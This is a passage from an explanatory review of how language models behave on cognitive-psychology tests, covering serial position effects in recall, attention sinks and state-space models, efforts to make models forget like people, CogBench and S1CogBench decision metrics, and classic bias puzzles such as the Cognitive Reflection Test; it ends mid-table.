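Salvatore and colleagues tested whether the tasks a model learns also shape the curve. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random starting values. The training data were 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns and contained no sentences.

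In the first task, free recall, a model had to output all 64 words in any order. Every word counted equally, and the researchers shuffled the target answers so that training did not reward any particular order. All three models learned to recall the lists almost perfectly, so their serial position curves were nearly flat. The primacy effect appeared in the other two measures, which showed that the models tended to begin with the first word and then move forwards through the list.

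In the second task, running span, the models had to recall only the last few words, with the number varying at random from 1 to 7. If each number is equally likely, a model must recall the last word in every trial, the one before it in six trials out of seven, and the seventh from the end in one out of seven. It never has to recall the first 57 words. The models recalled words better the closer they were to the end. This recency effect is hardly surprising, since training more often rewarded recalling words near the end.

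The third task combined the other two by asking a model to recall the last few words and then the whole list. The two GPT-2 models now recalled both ends of the list better than the middle, as people do. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now started from either the beginning or the end of the list.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary text prediction. A model received a list of 64 symbols and a short stretch copied from it, and had to supply the symbols that followed that stretch in the list. Accuracy was close to perfect when the training stretches came from anywhere in the list, or mostly from near the end. Training on a mix of the two produced a clear U-shape in both GPT-2 models and a much weaker one in Llama.

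Salvatore and colleagues interpret the U-shape as an adaptation to mixed demands on memory. This explains recency better than primacy, because the combined task requires the final words twice but the first word no more often than the thirtieth. To explain primacy, they rely on earlier theoretical work on human memory, which found that starting at the beginning can be the best strategy when every item matters equally. One possible reason is that a fixed starting point and small forward steps make it easier to cover a whole list without losing track. But Llama did the same combined task almost perfectly with a nearly flat curve, so the U-shape is not the best solution to the task and looks more like the result of too little capacity.

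To see whether the direction of reading matters, the researchers trained two other kinds of model on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a running summary, recalled the early words almost perfectly and usually began with the first. The second model, T5, lets each token draw on the tokens before and after it when reading the list. Its recall curve was flat, and it was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. Since T5 also writes its answer one token at a time, writing in sequence cannot be enough to produce primacy. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of causal masking.

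*Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a language model that also lets each token draw on the text both before and after it. The model found the right document at every position in prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens. In longer prompts, it did better on documents near the end but had no such advantage at the start.

### Attention sinks

In many transformers, the first few tokens receive most of the attention even when they carry almost no meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. Salvatore and colleagues measured them with a score for each token *k* in a sequence of *T* tokens:

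*α*(*k*) = (1/(*T* − *k* + 1)) Σᵢ *A*ᵢ,ₖ

*A*ᵢ,ₖ is the share of its attention that token *i* gives to token *k*, and the sum runs from *k* to the end of the sequence. The score is the average share that token *k* receives from the tokens that can attend to it. A score of 0.8 for the first token means that, on average, a fifth of the attention is left for all the other tokens. In these experiments, the first token marked the start of the list and had no content to remember.

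The researchers found the layers in which the first token scored above 0.8 and disrupted attention throughout those layers. This made no significant difference on running span. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models' recall curves lost their U-shape entirely, while Llama's recall fell only near the start of the list. In free recall, performance dropped most at the start.

Primacy therefore depends on the sinks in these models, but disrupting the sinks also lowered free recall across the whole list. Disrupting attention to other positions in GPT-2 Small impaired recall only around those positions. The sink seems to help the model retrieve items from anywhere in a long list, with the first items depending on it most. Removing the sinks therefore can't correct primacy without also impairing memory.

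### Primacy without attention

State-space models have no attention mechanism at all. They compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size and update it with each token. In a simplified form,

*h*ₜ = *a* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *x*ₜ

where *h*ₜ is the state after token *t*, *x*ₜ is the new input, and *a* sets how much of the old state survives. After 63 further steps, an *a* of 0.9 leaves about 0.1% of the first item's contribution, while an *a* of 0.999 leaves 94%. A model of this kind has many separate channels, some of which forget much faster than others.

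Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained one such model, S4, on lists of 64, 128 or 256 random integers. After each list, the model had to decide which of a series of numbers had been on it. It was most accurate for numbers at the beginning of the list and showed no recency effect. It did worst on the last numbers when asked about them immediately. This is puzzling because a state that fades over time ought to favour recent items. Morita found that training pushed the channels towards slower updates, which preserve older items, but this does not explain why the model remembered them better than recent ones.

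Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, studied two models that use a newer state-space design called Mamba. The models read lists of statements such as "Mike likes Todd" and then had to complete one of them. Accuracy was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. The researchers identified the channels that kept most of their early content to the end of the list. In the three layers where these channels were most common, they blocked the first statement from passing through them. Recall of the first statement fell sharply, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

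These channels explain how the first item survives, but not why it is recalled better than the tenth, which should survive in them at least as well. The first item may benefit from entering an empty memory. A Mamba model normally starts with a state of all zeros. In another experiment, the researchers filled the state of one layer with random numbers instead, and recall in the middle of the list improved and the curve became flatter.

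Reading in order does not always lead to primacy. Morita also trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it was equally accurate at every position, whereas the recurrent network of Salvatore and colleagues strongly favoured the start of the list. This may be because Morita's network had to recognise numbers, while the other had to recall words. Transformers scored perfectly on Morita's task, so it could not reveal any position effect in them.

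In models trained on ordinary text, architecture does not reliably predict whether a model favours earlier or later items. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) gave four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models prompts made of random tokens. One token appeared several times, each time followed by a different token, and the researchers measured which of those following tokens the model predicted next. Mistral favoured the later ones and Falcon-Mamba the earlier ones, while the position Gemma favoured changed as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern separated the transformers from the other models.

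### What random lists show about human text

After the 2023 experiment on gpt-3.5-turbo's label choices, the researchers suggested that models inherit primacy from human writing. As Morita points out, they always numbered the labels in list order, so the model may simply have preferred low numbers. Whether primacy is inherited is hard to test on a commercial chatbot, because its training data contain human writing throughout.

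A random sequence of nouns or integers contains no trace of what people remember, emphasise or put first. Models trained on such sequences still developed primacy, so human text is not necessary for it. The random prompts used by Bajaj and colleagues remove meaning from the test, but the models they tested had already learned from human writing, so their results are weaker evidence on this question.

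This does not rule out a human contribution in models that do learn from text. Salvatore and colleagues chose the memory demands in their tests and did not measure those of ordinary text. They cite research finding that something mentioned recently in news articles, emails and social media posts is more likely to come up again. Favouring recent information would therefore help a model predict such text. This preference would then come from human writing, but the model would be learning how topics recur rather than copying people's lapses of memory.

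The small scale of the experiments is a bigger limitation. The largest model has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the lists were only 64 items long. Llama's curve was already nearly flat, so the mechanism may matter little in much larger models, or may appear only in much longer prompts. The experiments also tested recall, not choices between options.

### How far model memory is from human memory

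A U-shaped curve can appear only when memory sometimes fails, and current models seldom fail on lists short enough for people to manage. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. The tasks included repeating digits, recognising words seen earlier, retelling a story and answering questions about a map. In the digit task, the lists grew longer until the participant made two errors at the same length. People averaged 6.88 digits. All nine models scored exactly 20, which suggests that the test stopped there and the models' limits are higher.

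The digits disappeared from the person's screen but stayed in the model's context window, so the model's task was closer to copying than to remembering. Models did worse when they had to keep track of changes. In the N-back task, which involves judging whether a letter matches the one shown one, two or three steps earlier, people were right 86.6% of the time, Llama 3 8B 71.7% and Llama 3.3 70B 31.5%. Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored zero but reached 84.8% when the researchers changed how it did the task, so the zero may reflect a problem with its answer format.

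Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, for example to serve as practice students for an AI tutor. They first told the models to simulate a human participant, and then added a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes. Finally, they gave each model a memory with four slots, about the number of chunks that people are thought to hold in mind at once. The model wrote notes in the slots while it could see the material, and afterwards had to answer from the notes alone. The results for digit span were:

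| Average digit span (people: 6.88) | Plain task | Told to act human | Reminded of limited memory | Four slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 20 | 20 | 13.3 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 20 | 19.8 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The instructions to act human made little difference, and the reminder affected only some models. The four slots brought several models close to the human average, but hardly restricted the two strongest. The prompt allowed at most three items per slot, or 12 digits in total. Claude recalled 20, so it must have exceeded the limit per slot.

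Across all ten tasks, the researchers compared the full distributions of the models' and people's scores. Their similarity measure equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and falls as they move apart. Telling the models to act human changed their average similarity by −0.002 to 0.035. The four slots raised it more, from 0.60 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.63 to 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.60 to 0.87 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. Showing GPT-5.4 the records of five real participants also helped, but only when the records came from the same task; records of people forgetting digits did not make it forget words.

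People and models with similar scores can forget in different ways. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right length 55% of the time. Models with the reminder gave the right length in 87% of their wrong answers, since they tended to repeat the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. Models with four slots often gave the beginning of the list correctly and left out the rest. The prompt had told them to fill the slots from the beginning and accept the loss of whatever did not fit, which could explain why this looks like an extreme primacy effect.

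People's errors also come in runs. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with four slots. A model can therefore match the average human span even though its errors are more scattered or more clustered than people's.

Wang and colleagues also used the method to predict which of two short biographies readers would remember better. They tested 100 people on different versions of the texts, some with repeated facts and some with irrelevant details. Without the slots, the strongest models predicted that readers would answer every question correctly, so they were useless for choosing between texts. The best predictor was Llama 3 8B with four slots, the same combination that scored zero on digit span. Its predictions matched people's results on about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

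## Running CogBench and scoring how a model learns and decides

An order effect can show in one answer and primacy in one recalled list, but other habits, such as how quickly someone abandons an option that has stopped giving rewards, appear only over a series of choices. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) adapts seven psychology experiments on learning and decision-making, most of which involve repeated choices, and derives ten behavioural metrics from them. The first version reported results for 35 models, and the version published later that year covers 40. Unrelated benchmarks share the name, including *CogBench* (2025), which is about detecting cognitive impairment from speech.

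CogBench presents each experiment as a text prompt. After every choice, a program adds the choice and its outcome to the prompt and asks for the next choice. The model's weights never change, so any learning comes from reading this growing record. The prompt usually ends with an unfinished answer, such as "Machine", so the model only has to supply the next token. The researchers set the temperature to zero. They also shortened some tasks to fit small context windows. For example, models played about 80 rounds of one game that people had played for 400. In six of the seven experiments, a program generates new problems for each run, so a model cannot recall the answers from its training data.

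| Experiment | Behavioural metrics | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | Weight on the prior, weight on the evidence | Give both too little weight, to a similar degree |
| Horizon task | Directed exploration, random exploration | Use both kinds |
| Restless bandit | Metacognition | Judge the quality of their own choices, with varying success |
| Instrumental learning | Learning rate, optimism bias | Learn more from good surprises than from bad ones |
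| Two-step task | Model-basedness | Mix planning with repeating what paid off |
| Temporal discounting | Preference for sooner money | Prefer gains now |
| Balloon task | Risk-taking | Differ in ways that match their risk-taking elsewhere |

### Weighing the prior against the evidence

In the urn experiment, a wheel of fortune has ten sections, each marked F or J. Someone spins it to select urn F or urn J and then draws a ball from that urn. The model receives the contents of both urns and the ball's colour, and estimates the probability that the ball came from urn F.

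To measure departures from Bayes' rule, Coda-Forno and colleagues give the odds before the draw and the strength of the evidence separate weights, as exponents:

odds after = (odds before)^*β*₁ × (strength of evidence)^*β*₂

Suppose the wheel has six sections marked F and four marked J. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue ones, urn J holds two red and eight blue, and the ball drawn is red. Before the draw, the odds in favor of urn F are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Red balls are four times as common in urn F, so the strength of the evidence is 4. With both weights at 1, as in Bayes' rule, the odds become 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. Someone who halves the weight on the evidence replaces 4 with its square root, 2, which gives odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75.

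One answer cannot reveal both weights. An answer of 0.75 also fits a weight of 0.66 on the prior and 0.6 on the evidence. The researchers therefore vary the wheel and the urns over 100 runs and take logarithms, which turns the formula into a straight-line relationship that they can fit by ordinary regression:

log(odds after) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ log(odds before) + *β*₂ log(strength of evidence)

The extra term, *β*₀, captures a constant lean towards one urn. The performance metric is one minus the distance between the model's answer and the correct probability. An answer of 0.75 in the example scores 0.893, so a model can give the evidence half its proper weight and still look fairly accurate.

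### Exploring and learning from rewards

The Horizon task begins with four past payouts from two slot machines, after which the model makes either one more choice or six. In one example, machine J paid 15 and 11 dollars, and machine F paid 37 and 28. With one choice left, F is clearly better. With six left, trying the other machine may be worthwhile because the player can use what it learns in later rounds. The analysis looks at the first free choice and asks whether the longer horizon changes it:

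choice = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d* + *b*₂*h* + *b*₃(*d* × *h*)

Here *d* is the difference between the machines' past rewards, and *h* records whether the horizon is long or short. Directed exploration means choosing the less familiar machine to learn about it. CogBench measures this as the value of *b*₂ in games that start with three payouts from one machine and one from the other. Random exploration means choosing more noisily, so that the difference in rewards matters less. CogBench measures this as the value of *b*₃ in games that start with two payouts from each machine.

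In the instrumental learning task, the model makes 96 visits to four casinos, each with its own pair of machines. Every machine pays one dollar with a fixed probability of either 75% or 25%. To describe how the model learns, the researchers fit the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of learning from rewards:

*V*new = *V*old + *α*(*r* − *V*old)

*V* is the value the player currently assigns to a machine, *r* is the reward just received, and *α* is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the reward was than expected. A softmax then converts the two machines' values into the probability of choosing each one, just as it converts a language model's token scores into probabilities. The fitted learning rate is the one that makes the model's choices most probable.

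For the optimism bias, the researchers fit one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones, and subtract:

optimism bias = *α*⁺ − *α*⁻

Suppose a player values a machine at 0.5, then wins and then loses. With a learning rate of 0.2 for both outcomes, the value rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.48. With rates of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses, it rises to 0.7 and falls to 0.63, and the optimism bias is the difference between the rates, 0.3. But a player that keeps choosing the same machine after every loss, for any reason, will also appear to learn little from losses. A high score is therefore weak evidence of optimism in a model that tends to repeat its choices.

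### Confidence and planning

The restless bandit also has two slot machines, but they change places. One pays about 60 dollars on average and the other about 40, and every 18 to 22 rounds they swap. After each choice, the model states its confidence that it picked the better machine, from 0 to 1. Coda-Forno and colleagues score metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, as

score = 1 − (accuracy − scaled confidence)²

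Accuracy is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Scaled confidence is the model's confidence rating, rescaled so that its lowest rating becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With a scaled confidence of 0.9, a wrong choice scores 0.19 and a right one scores 0.99.

This formula partly rewards skill at the game. A model that picks the better machine 90% of the time and almost always states its highest confidence scores about 0.90, although its confidence barely helps identify which choices were wrong. A model that is right half the time and almost always states the midpoint scores about 0.75. Stretching the confidence range also hides overconfidence, since answers that run from 0.90 to 0.95 are scored as if they covered the whole scale.

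In the two-step task, the model travels in search of treasure for 20 days. Each day it takes a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, trades with one of two aliens there, and receives treasure or junk. The ship reaches the chosen planet only 70% of the time. Suppose the model chooses Y, lands on X by accident and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever paid off will choose Y again. A player who understands the ships will choose X, because that is the likelier way back to the same alien. Psychologists call simple repetition model-free and planning of this kind model-based. The analysis predicts whether the player repeats its choice of planet:

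stay = *b*₀ + *b*₁*r* + *b*₂*c* + *b*₃(*r* × *c*)

*r* is 1 if the last trip brought treasure, and *c* is 1 if the ship reached the intended planet. Model-basedness is *b*₃. A planner might repeat its choice 80% of the time after finding treasure on the intended planet or junk on the wrong one, and 40% of the time otherwise. Treasure then raises the repeat rate by 40 points after a normal trip and lowers it by 40 after a diverted one, so *b*₃ is 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8. For a player who repeats any choice that brought treasure, treasure has the same effect after both kinds of trip, so *b*₃ is zero. Both strategies earn the same on average in this version of the task, so we can't tell which one a model uses from how much treasure it finds.

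### Patience and risk

In the temporal discounting task, the model chooses between, for example, 500 dollars now and 550 dollars in 12 months. The later amount changes with the model's answers to find the point at which the model switches. The task has three sets of questions, one about payments rather than gains, and four single questions about known inconsistencies in people's choices, such as treating a delay differently when they could pay to avoid it. The total score runs from 0 for a model that always waits to 19 for one that always takes the sooner option.

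In the balloon task, the model earns a point for each inflation that doesn't burst the balloon, but loses that balloon's points if it bursts. The model plays 30 balloons of three types. The first inflation has a 1 in 8, 1 in 32 or 1 in 128 chance of bursting the balloon, depending on its type, and the chance rises with each further inflation. Studies of people usually measure risk-taking by the average number of inflations on balloons that did not burst. Coda-Forno and colleagues counted inflations on all balloons because some models kept inflating until every balloon burst.

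People who take more risks in this game also tend to report more risky behaviour in their lives, which is why psychologists take the result seriously. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown such a link for language models. Until someone does, we can't conclude that a model that bursts every balloon would also take risks in other situations.

### Putting the scores on a human scale

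The raw scores are in different units, so the researchers rescale each one:

scaled score = (model − random player) ÷ (average person − random player)

A random player scores 0 and the average person scores 1. If random choices earn 50 dollars, people earn 54 and a model earns 56, the model scores 1.5. A score above 1 means the model did better than people if the metric measures performance, but only that it showed more of the behaviour if the metric is behavioural. A model with an optimism score of 3 is further from human behaviour than one with a score of 0.5.

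The scale greatly exaggerates small differences between models when people do only slightly better than random, because the formula then divides by a small number. It also ignores the variation between people, so a score of 0.6 could be typical of a third of humanity or outside the human range. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later set of 13 tasks, accounts for this variation by also dividing the distance between a model and the human average by the standard deviation across people.

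### What the models of 2024 did

The models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' study, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of LLaMA-2, are long out of date. Of the seven best known, GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human-level performance in five of the six tasks that have a performance score. All seven did well on the urn and casino tasks, while most struggled with the restless bandit. None of the seven behaved like people on more than half of the behavioural metrics.

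The Horizon task shows why the two kinds of metric can disagree. Almost all of these models earned more than people, but most hardly explored. They chose the machine with the better record and stayed with it. This works well in a game of at most six choices, because little time remains to benefit from a discovery. A high reward on this task is therefore not enough to show that a model balances exploring and exploiting well.

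In the urn task, all seven models placed much more weight on the wheel (the prior) than on the ball (the evidence). In the worked example, a full weight on the prior and a quarter weight on the evidence would give an answer of 0.68 instead of 0.857. People underweight both about equally, so their error differs from the models'. Because the models' kind of error barely lowers the performance metric, they still scored well for accuracy.

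Nearly all of them also showed a strong optimism bias and a high learning rate. The commercial models that could do the two-step task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was much more model-based. In temporal discounting, GPT-4 was close to people. Text-bison (a Google model) and the base version of LLaMA-2-70 were short-sighted, while Claude and the chat version of LLaMA-2-70 were unusually patient.

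No model did well on the balloon task. The models either didn't inflate the balloon at all or kept inflating it until it burst. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version did opposite things but earned the same low reward, because an empty balloon and a burst one both earn nothing. Recording only points would not have shown this difference in behavior.

### What randomness means at a temperature of zero

The chat version of LLaMA-2-70 scored higher than people on random exploration, even though it ran at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model should choose the same machine if the same game comes up twice, while a person who explores at random may choose differently.

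A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still get this score because *b*₃ compares different games. It shows that the model's choices depended less on the difference in rewards when more choices remained. In people, noise would produce this pattern. In such a model, something else in the prompt must have produced it, such as the exact numbers, the order of the payouts or the letters on the machines. "Random exploration" here means variation that the regression cannot explain, which may have nothing to do with exploring.

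A temperature of zero can also hide variation in a model's choice probabilities. Hou (2026) found an example in *S1CogBench*, a set of 24 tasks released in November 2026 that includes versions of all seven CogBench tasks. Minitaur, a Llama model trained further on human choices, played a restless bandit for 800 rounds. The probability it gave to machine F varied between 0.56 and 0.93, but because it was always above one half, Minitaur chose F every time.

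The same effect could explain some of the all-or-nothing behaviour with balloons. Suppose a model gives "inflate" a probability of 60% at every step. If the program draws its answers at random, the model will inflate a balloon 1.5 times on average before it stops, leaving aside bursts. At a temperature of zero, it will never stop, while a model that gives "inflate" a probability of 40% will never start. Two models with fairly similar preferences could therefore score at opposite ends of the scale.

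The rule for turning probabilities into choices can change which model scores higher. In Hou's version of the Horizon task, Intern-Decision, a small model built for making decisions, chose the better machine 78.7% of the time under its usual rule, and Minitaur did so 71.7% of the time under its own. But Minitaur scored higher when both models always took their most probable option (84.0% to 78.7%) and when both drew at random according to their probabilities (70.9% to 62.8%).

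### Size, human feedback and prompting

Coda-Forno and colleagues used regression to test how features of the 35 models related to their behaviour. Larger models performed better and were more model-based. The amount of training data and the inclusion of computer code made no clear difference. Models trained with RLHF scored higher on metacognition. Commercial models took more risks than open ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

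The researchers list 35 models, but 24 were versions of LLaMA-2 and only six were commercial, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests. The regression allows for shared ancestry, but the sample still has few independent families. The researchers also had to estimate the sizes of several commercial models. The result on risk is especially fragile, since a few commercial models that inflate every balloon could account for much of it.

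The best-known finding is that RLHF makes models more like people. The researchers first drew a map of the models with UMAP, a method that squeezes many measurements into two dimensions so that similar cases end up near each other. On the map, models with RLHF were about twice as close to people as models without it. But UMAP bends and stretches distances to make the picture fit, so a ratio of distances on the map has no clear meaning. Across the ten original metrics, the researchers measured ordinary straight-line distance:

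distance = √ Σₖ (*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²

where *m*ₖ is the model's score on metric *k* and *h*ₖ is the human score. By this measure, the models with RLHF were 11.7% closer on average. If the others were 10 units from people, the RLHF models were 8.83 units away, and "twice as close" would have meant 5. The smaller figure is the one to quote. Even that is a plain difference between two groups, and the RLHF group contained GPT-4 and other large commercial models, so some of it could come from size or from other training.

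Later evidence points the other way. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three of CogBench's four, found that models with instruction tuning or reasoning training predicted people's choices slightly worse than their base models did, across three families of open models. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction tuning grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. In this predictive test, the model is given what a person has done so far and forecasts the next response, whereas in CogBench, a generative test, the model makes all the choices itself. A model could improve on one test while getting worse on the other, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. Together they give little support to a general claim that RLHF makes models more human-like. By contrast, *Centaur* (2024)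 reports that a Llama model trained on human choices moved closer to people on all ten CogBench metrics.

The researchers also tested chain-of-thought and step-back prompting on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Step-back prompting asked the model to state the relevant general principles before reasoning. For both techniques, the models could write up to 300 tokens instead of one.

| Average change | Chain-of-thought | Step-back |
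|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the urns | +9.01% | +3.10% |
| Model-basedness in the two-step task | +64.59% | +118.59% |

The gains in accuracy are improvements by the standard of Bayes' rule, but the gains in model-basedness are harder to judge because more planning brings no extra treasure in this task. Even without help, GPT-4 was more model-based than people, so a further rise would move it further from human behaviour.

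### CogBench on Qwen3 in 2026

Researchers still use CogBench to test reasoning. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran it in June 2026 on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off. They compared the model with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with reasoning off but using their own prompting system. At each step, the system has the model analyse the problem from two angles, chosen from a list inspired by brain networks and a theory of human reasoning. Each decision takes 11 to 39 calls to the model.

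| Average scaled score ± standard error | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | −0.41 ± 0.53 | 1.18 ± 0.43 | 0.01 ± 0.76 |
| Reasoning on | 1.03 ± 0.29 | 1.34 ± 0.27 | 0.40 ± 0.44 |
| NeuReasoner prompts | 1.52 ± 0.55 | 1.32 ± 0.28 | 1.82 ± 0.42 |

Javadov and colleagues conclude that good prompting can often match the benefits of reasoning training. The averages tend to support this, but they are very uncertain. With reasoning on, the largest model scored lower than the smallest. The averages also include temporal discounting, where a higher score does not mean better performance.

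The human scale can exaggerate differences in reward. In the Horizon task, the smallest model's score went from −0.71 without reasoning to 4.37 with the new prompts. In the two-step task, the largest model scored −2.16 with one method and 2.67 with another. Both tasks probably have a narrow gap between random and human reward, so a small change in reward can produce a large change in score. The two-step results also come from a single session of about 25 trips, and the measure of model-basedness depends on the trips with a diverted ship, of which there would normally be only seven or eight.

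Javadov and colleagues give full figures for two model sizes, 8B and 32B. Without reasoning, both had the same metacognition score, −1.898. Models of different sizes are unlikely to have exactly equal insight into their own choices, so it is more likely that both followed the same fixed pattern of answers. With the new prompts, the scores rose to 0.11 and 0.45.

The prompts raised directed exploration in the 8B model from 0.12 to 1.36, slightly above the human level. In the 32B model it rose only from −1.13 to −0.61, still below the level expected from random choice. Both models still did poorly on the balloon task. In a comparison based on one run of the task, the best score from any prompting method was 0.27 for the 8B model and 0.06 for the 32B model, compared with 1 for people. On the balloon task and the restless bandit, Qwen3's own reasoning mode did better than the new prompts. These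 are the two tasks in which a player has to notice that the odds are changing.

### S1CogBench and newer models

Hou designed S1CogBench for models that pick one of the permitted options without writing any text. Companies use these models for quick automatic decisions, such as where to send a customer's request. The benchmark covers seven open models, a commercial one called Jev and, on selected tasks, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models. The table gives results for six of the CogBench tasks. Nox, a small decision model, did best among the open models on all six. The reference is a standard that varies by task, such as an exact solution or a simple learning rule fitted to people's choices.

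| Task | Random | Nox | Jev | Claude Haiku | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns: average error | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Horizon: % best choices | 50.0 | 86.0 | 82.9 | not run | 74.6 |
| Restless bandit: % best choices | 50.0 | 69.0 | 63.9 | not run | 68.8 |
| Instrumental learning: % best choices | 75.0 | 89.8 | 86.7 | not run | 94.9 |
| Two-step: average reward | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
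| Balloons: average reward | 0.84 | 4.72 | 1.76 | 6.27 | 10.49 |

Rewards in the two-step row fall within a narrow range. If the reference were the human average, Jev's reward of 0.55 would become a scaled score of about 2.5, although it is only 0.03 above the reference.

In the urn task, Claude Haiku, which reasons before it answers, had an average error of 0.001, too small for the heavy overweighting of the prior that every well-known model showed in 2024. The small open models may still overweight the prior. Six of the seven made larger errors when the ball was the more informative clue (0.28 to 0.31) than when the wheel was (0.18 to 0.28). Giving too little weight to the evidence from the ball would produce this pattern, though Hou did not fit the weights themselves.

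Models have also continued to earn high rewards without exploring much. Hou gave eight models the same game histories that people had seen and compared their first free choices. When people had six choices left instead of one, they picked the less familiar machine 10 percentage points more often. The models' predicted change ranged from a 0.5-point decrease to a 2.6-point increase. All eight models responded less than people did, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for each model, though the human figure comes from only six participants. Nox chose the better machine more often than a learning rule fitted to people did.

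The restless bandit task distinguished models that adapt from models that only score above chance. Jev chose the new best machine 36.7% of the time in the first five rounds after a swap and 85.0% of the time in rounds 15 to 19. Intern-Decision rose from 42.0% to 91.3%. Four other models were still at 55% or below in rounds 15 to 19, not counting Minitaur, which made the same choice all 800 times.

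Models still vary as widely in risk-taking and patience as they did in 2024. Three of the open models earned nothing on the balloon task, and even Claude Haiku earned well under the reference. In temporal discounting, the share of choices for the later reward ranged from 0% for three open models to 90% for Qwen3.5-4B. Each share is based on the six to ten questions that the model answered.

For metacognition, Hou and colleagues avoided some of the problems with CogBench's formula by measuring the probability that a model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the model's confidence gives no information about which answers are correct, however accurate the model is. On general-knowledge questions, 54 open models averaged 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. In a separate task that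 offered a high or a low bet on each answer, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet.

No one appears to have run all of CogBench on the leading commercial models of late 2026. Claude Haiku played only some of the tasks in S1CogBench, and most of the other recent evidence comes from small open models. Newer and larger models have been tested on other psychology experiments. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 258 such experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. On text questions, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. But CogGym asks for separate judgements, such as who is to blame for an accident, and the models don't learn from the results of their own choices. Its scores therefore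 cannot show whether the newest models explore more than GPT-4 did, or whether they can judge when to stop inflating a balloon.

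## Measuring decision biases with paired scenarios

CogBench follows a model over many rounds of choices, but most of the biases Tversky and Kahneman described appear in a single answer to a short written problem. Researchers first gave language models the original problems one at a time. Later they generated thousands of scenarios and compared a model's answers to two versions of each.

### Single puzzles and GPT-3

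In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology. In the Linda problem, it chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller", as most people do. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. For example, when asked how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, it answered 100 minutes instead of 5. On a base-rate problem about taxis, GPT-3 did better than people usually do.

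GPT-3 solved six of the twelve problems and made common human mistakes on the other six. Binz and Schulz therefore classed all twelve answers as human-like. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 resembles people, because they counted every correct answer as human-like, as well as the usual mistakes. GPT-3's training text may also have included these famous problems and their solutions.

Small changes to the problems produced much stranger answers. In the taxi problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. Another problem involves choosing which of four cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. When the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, which most people fail to do. When the same cards were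 listed as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K.

A third change made the bat in the well-known bat-and-ball puzzle cost a dollar more "than the bat", and GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong price for the ball. A hurried person might miss that too, but few people would say there was a 20% chance that a cab was black in a city where every cab is blue or green.

Binz and Schulz also used pairs of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had designed to reveal how people treat risk. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases they looked for. For example, it gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%.

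### Errors that grew with model size and then disappeared

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, prepared 150 new CRT problems to avoid the famous wordings. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents. The tempting answer is 40 cents, but then the potato alone would cost $1.40. They gave the problems to about 450 people and to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards, later adding GPT-4.

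| % of answers | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
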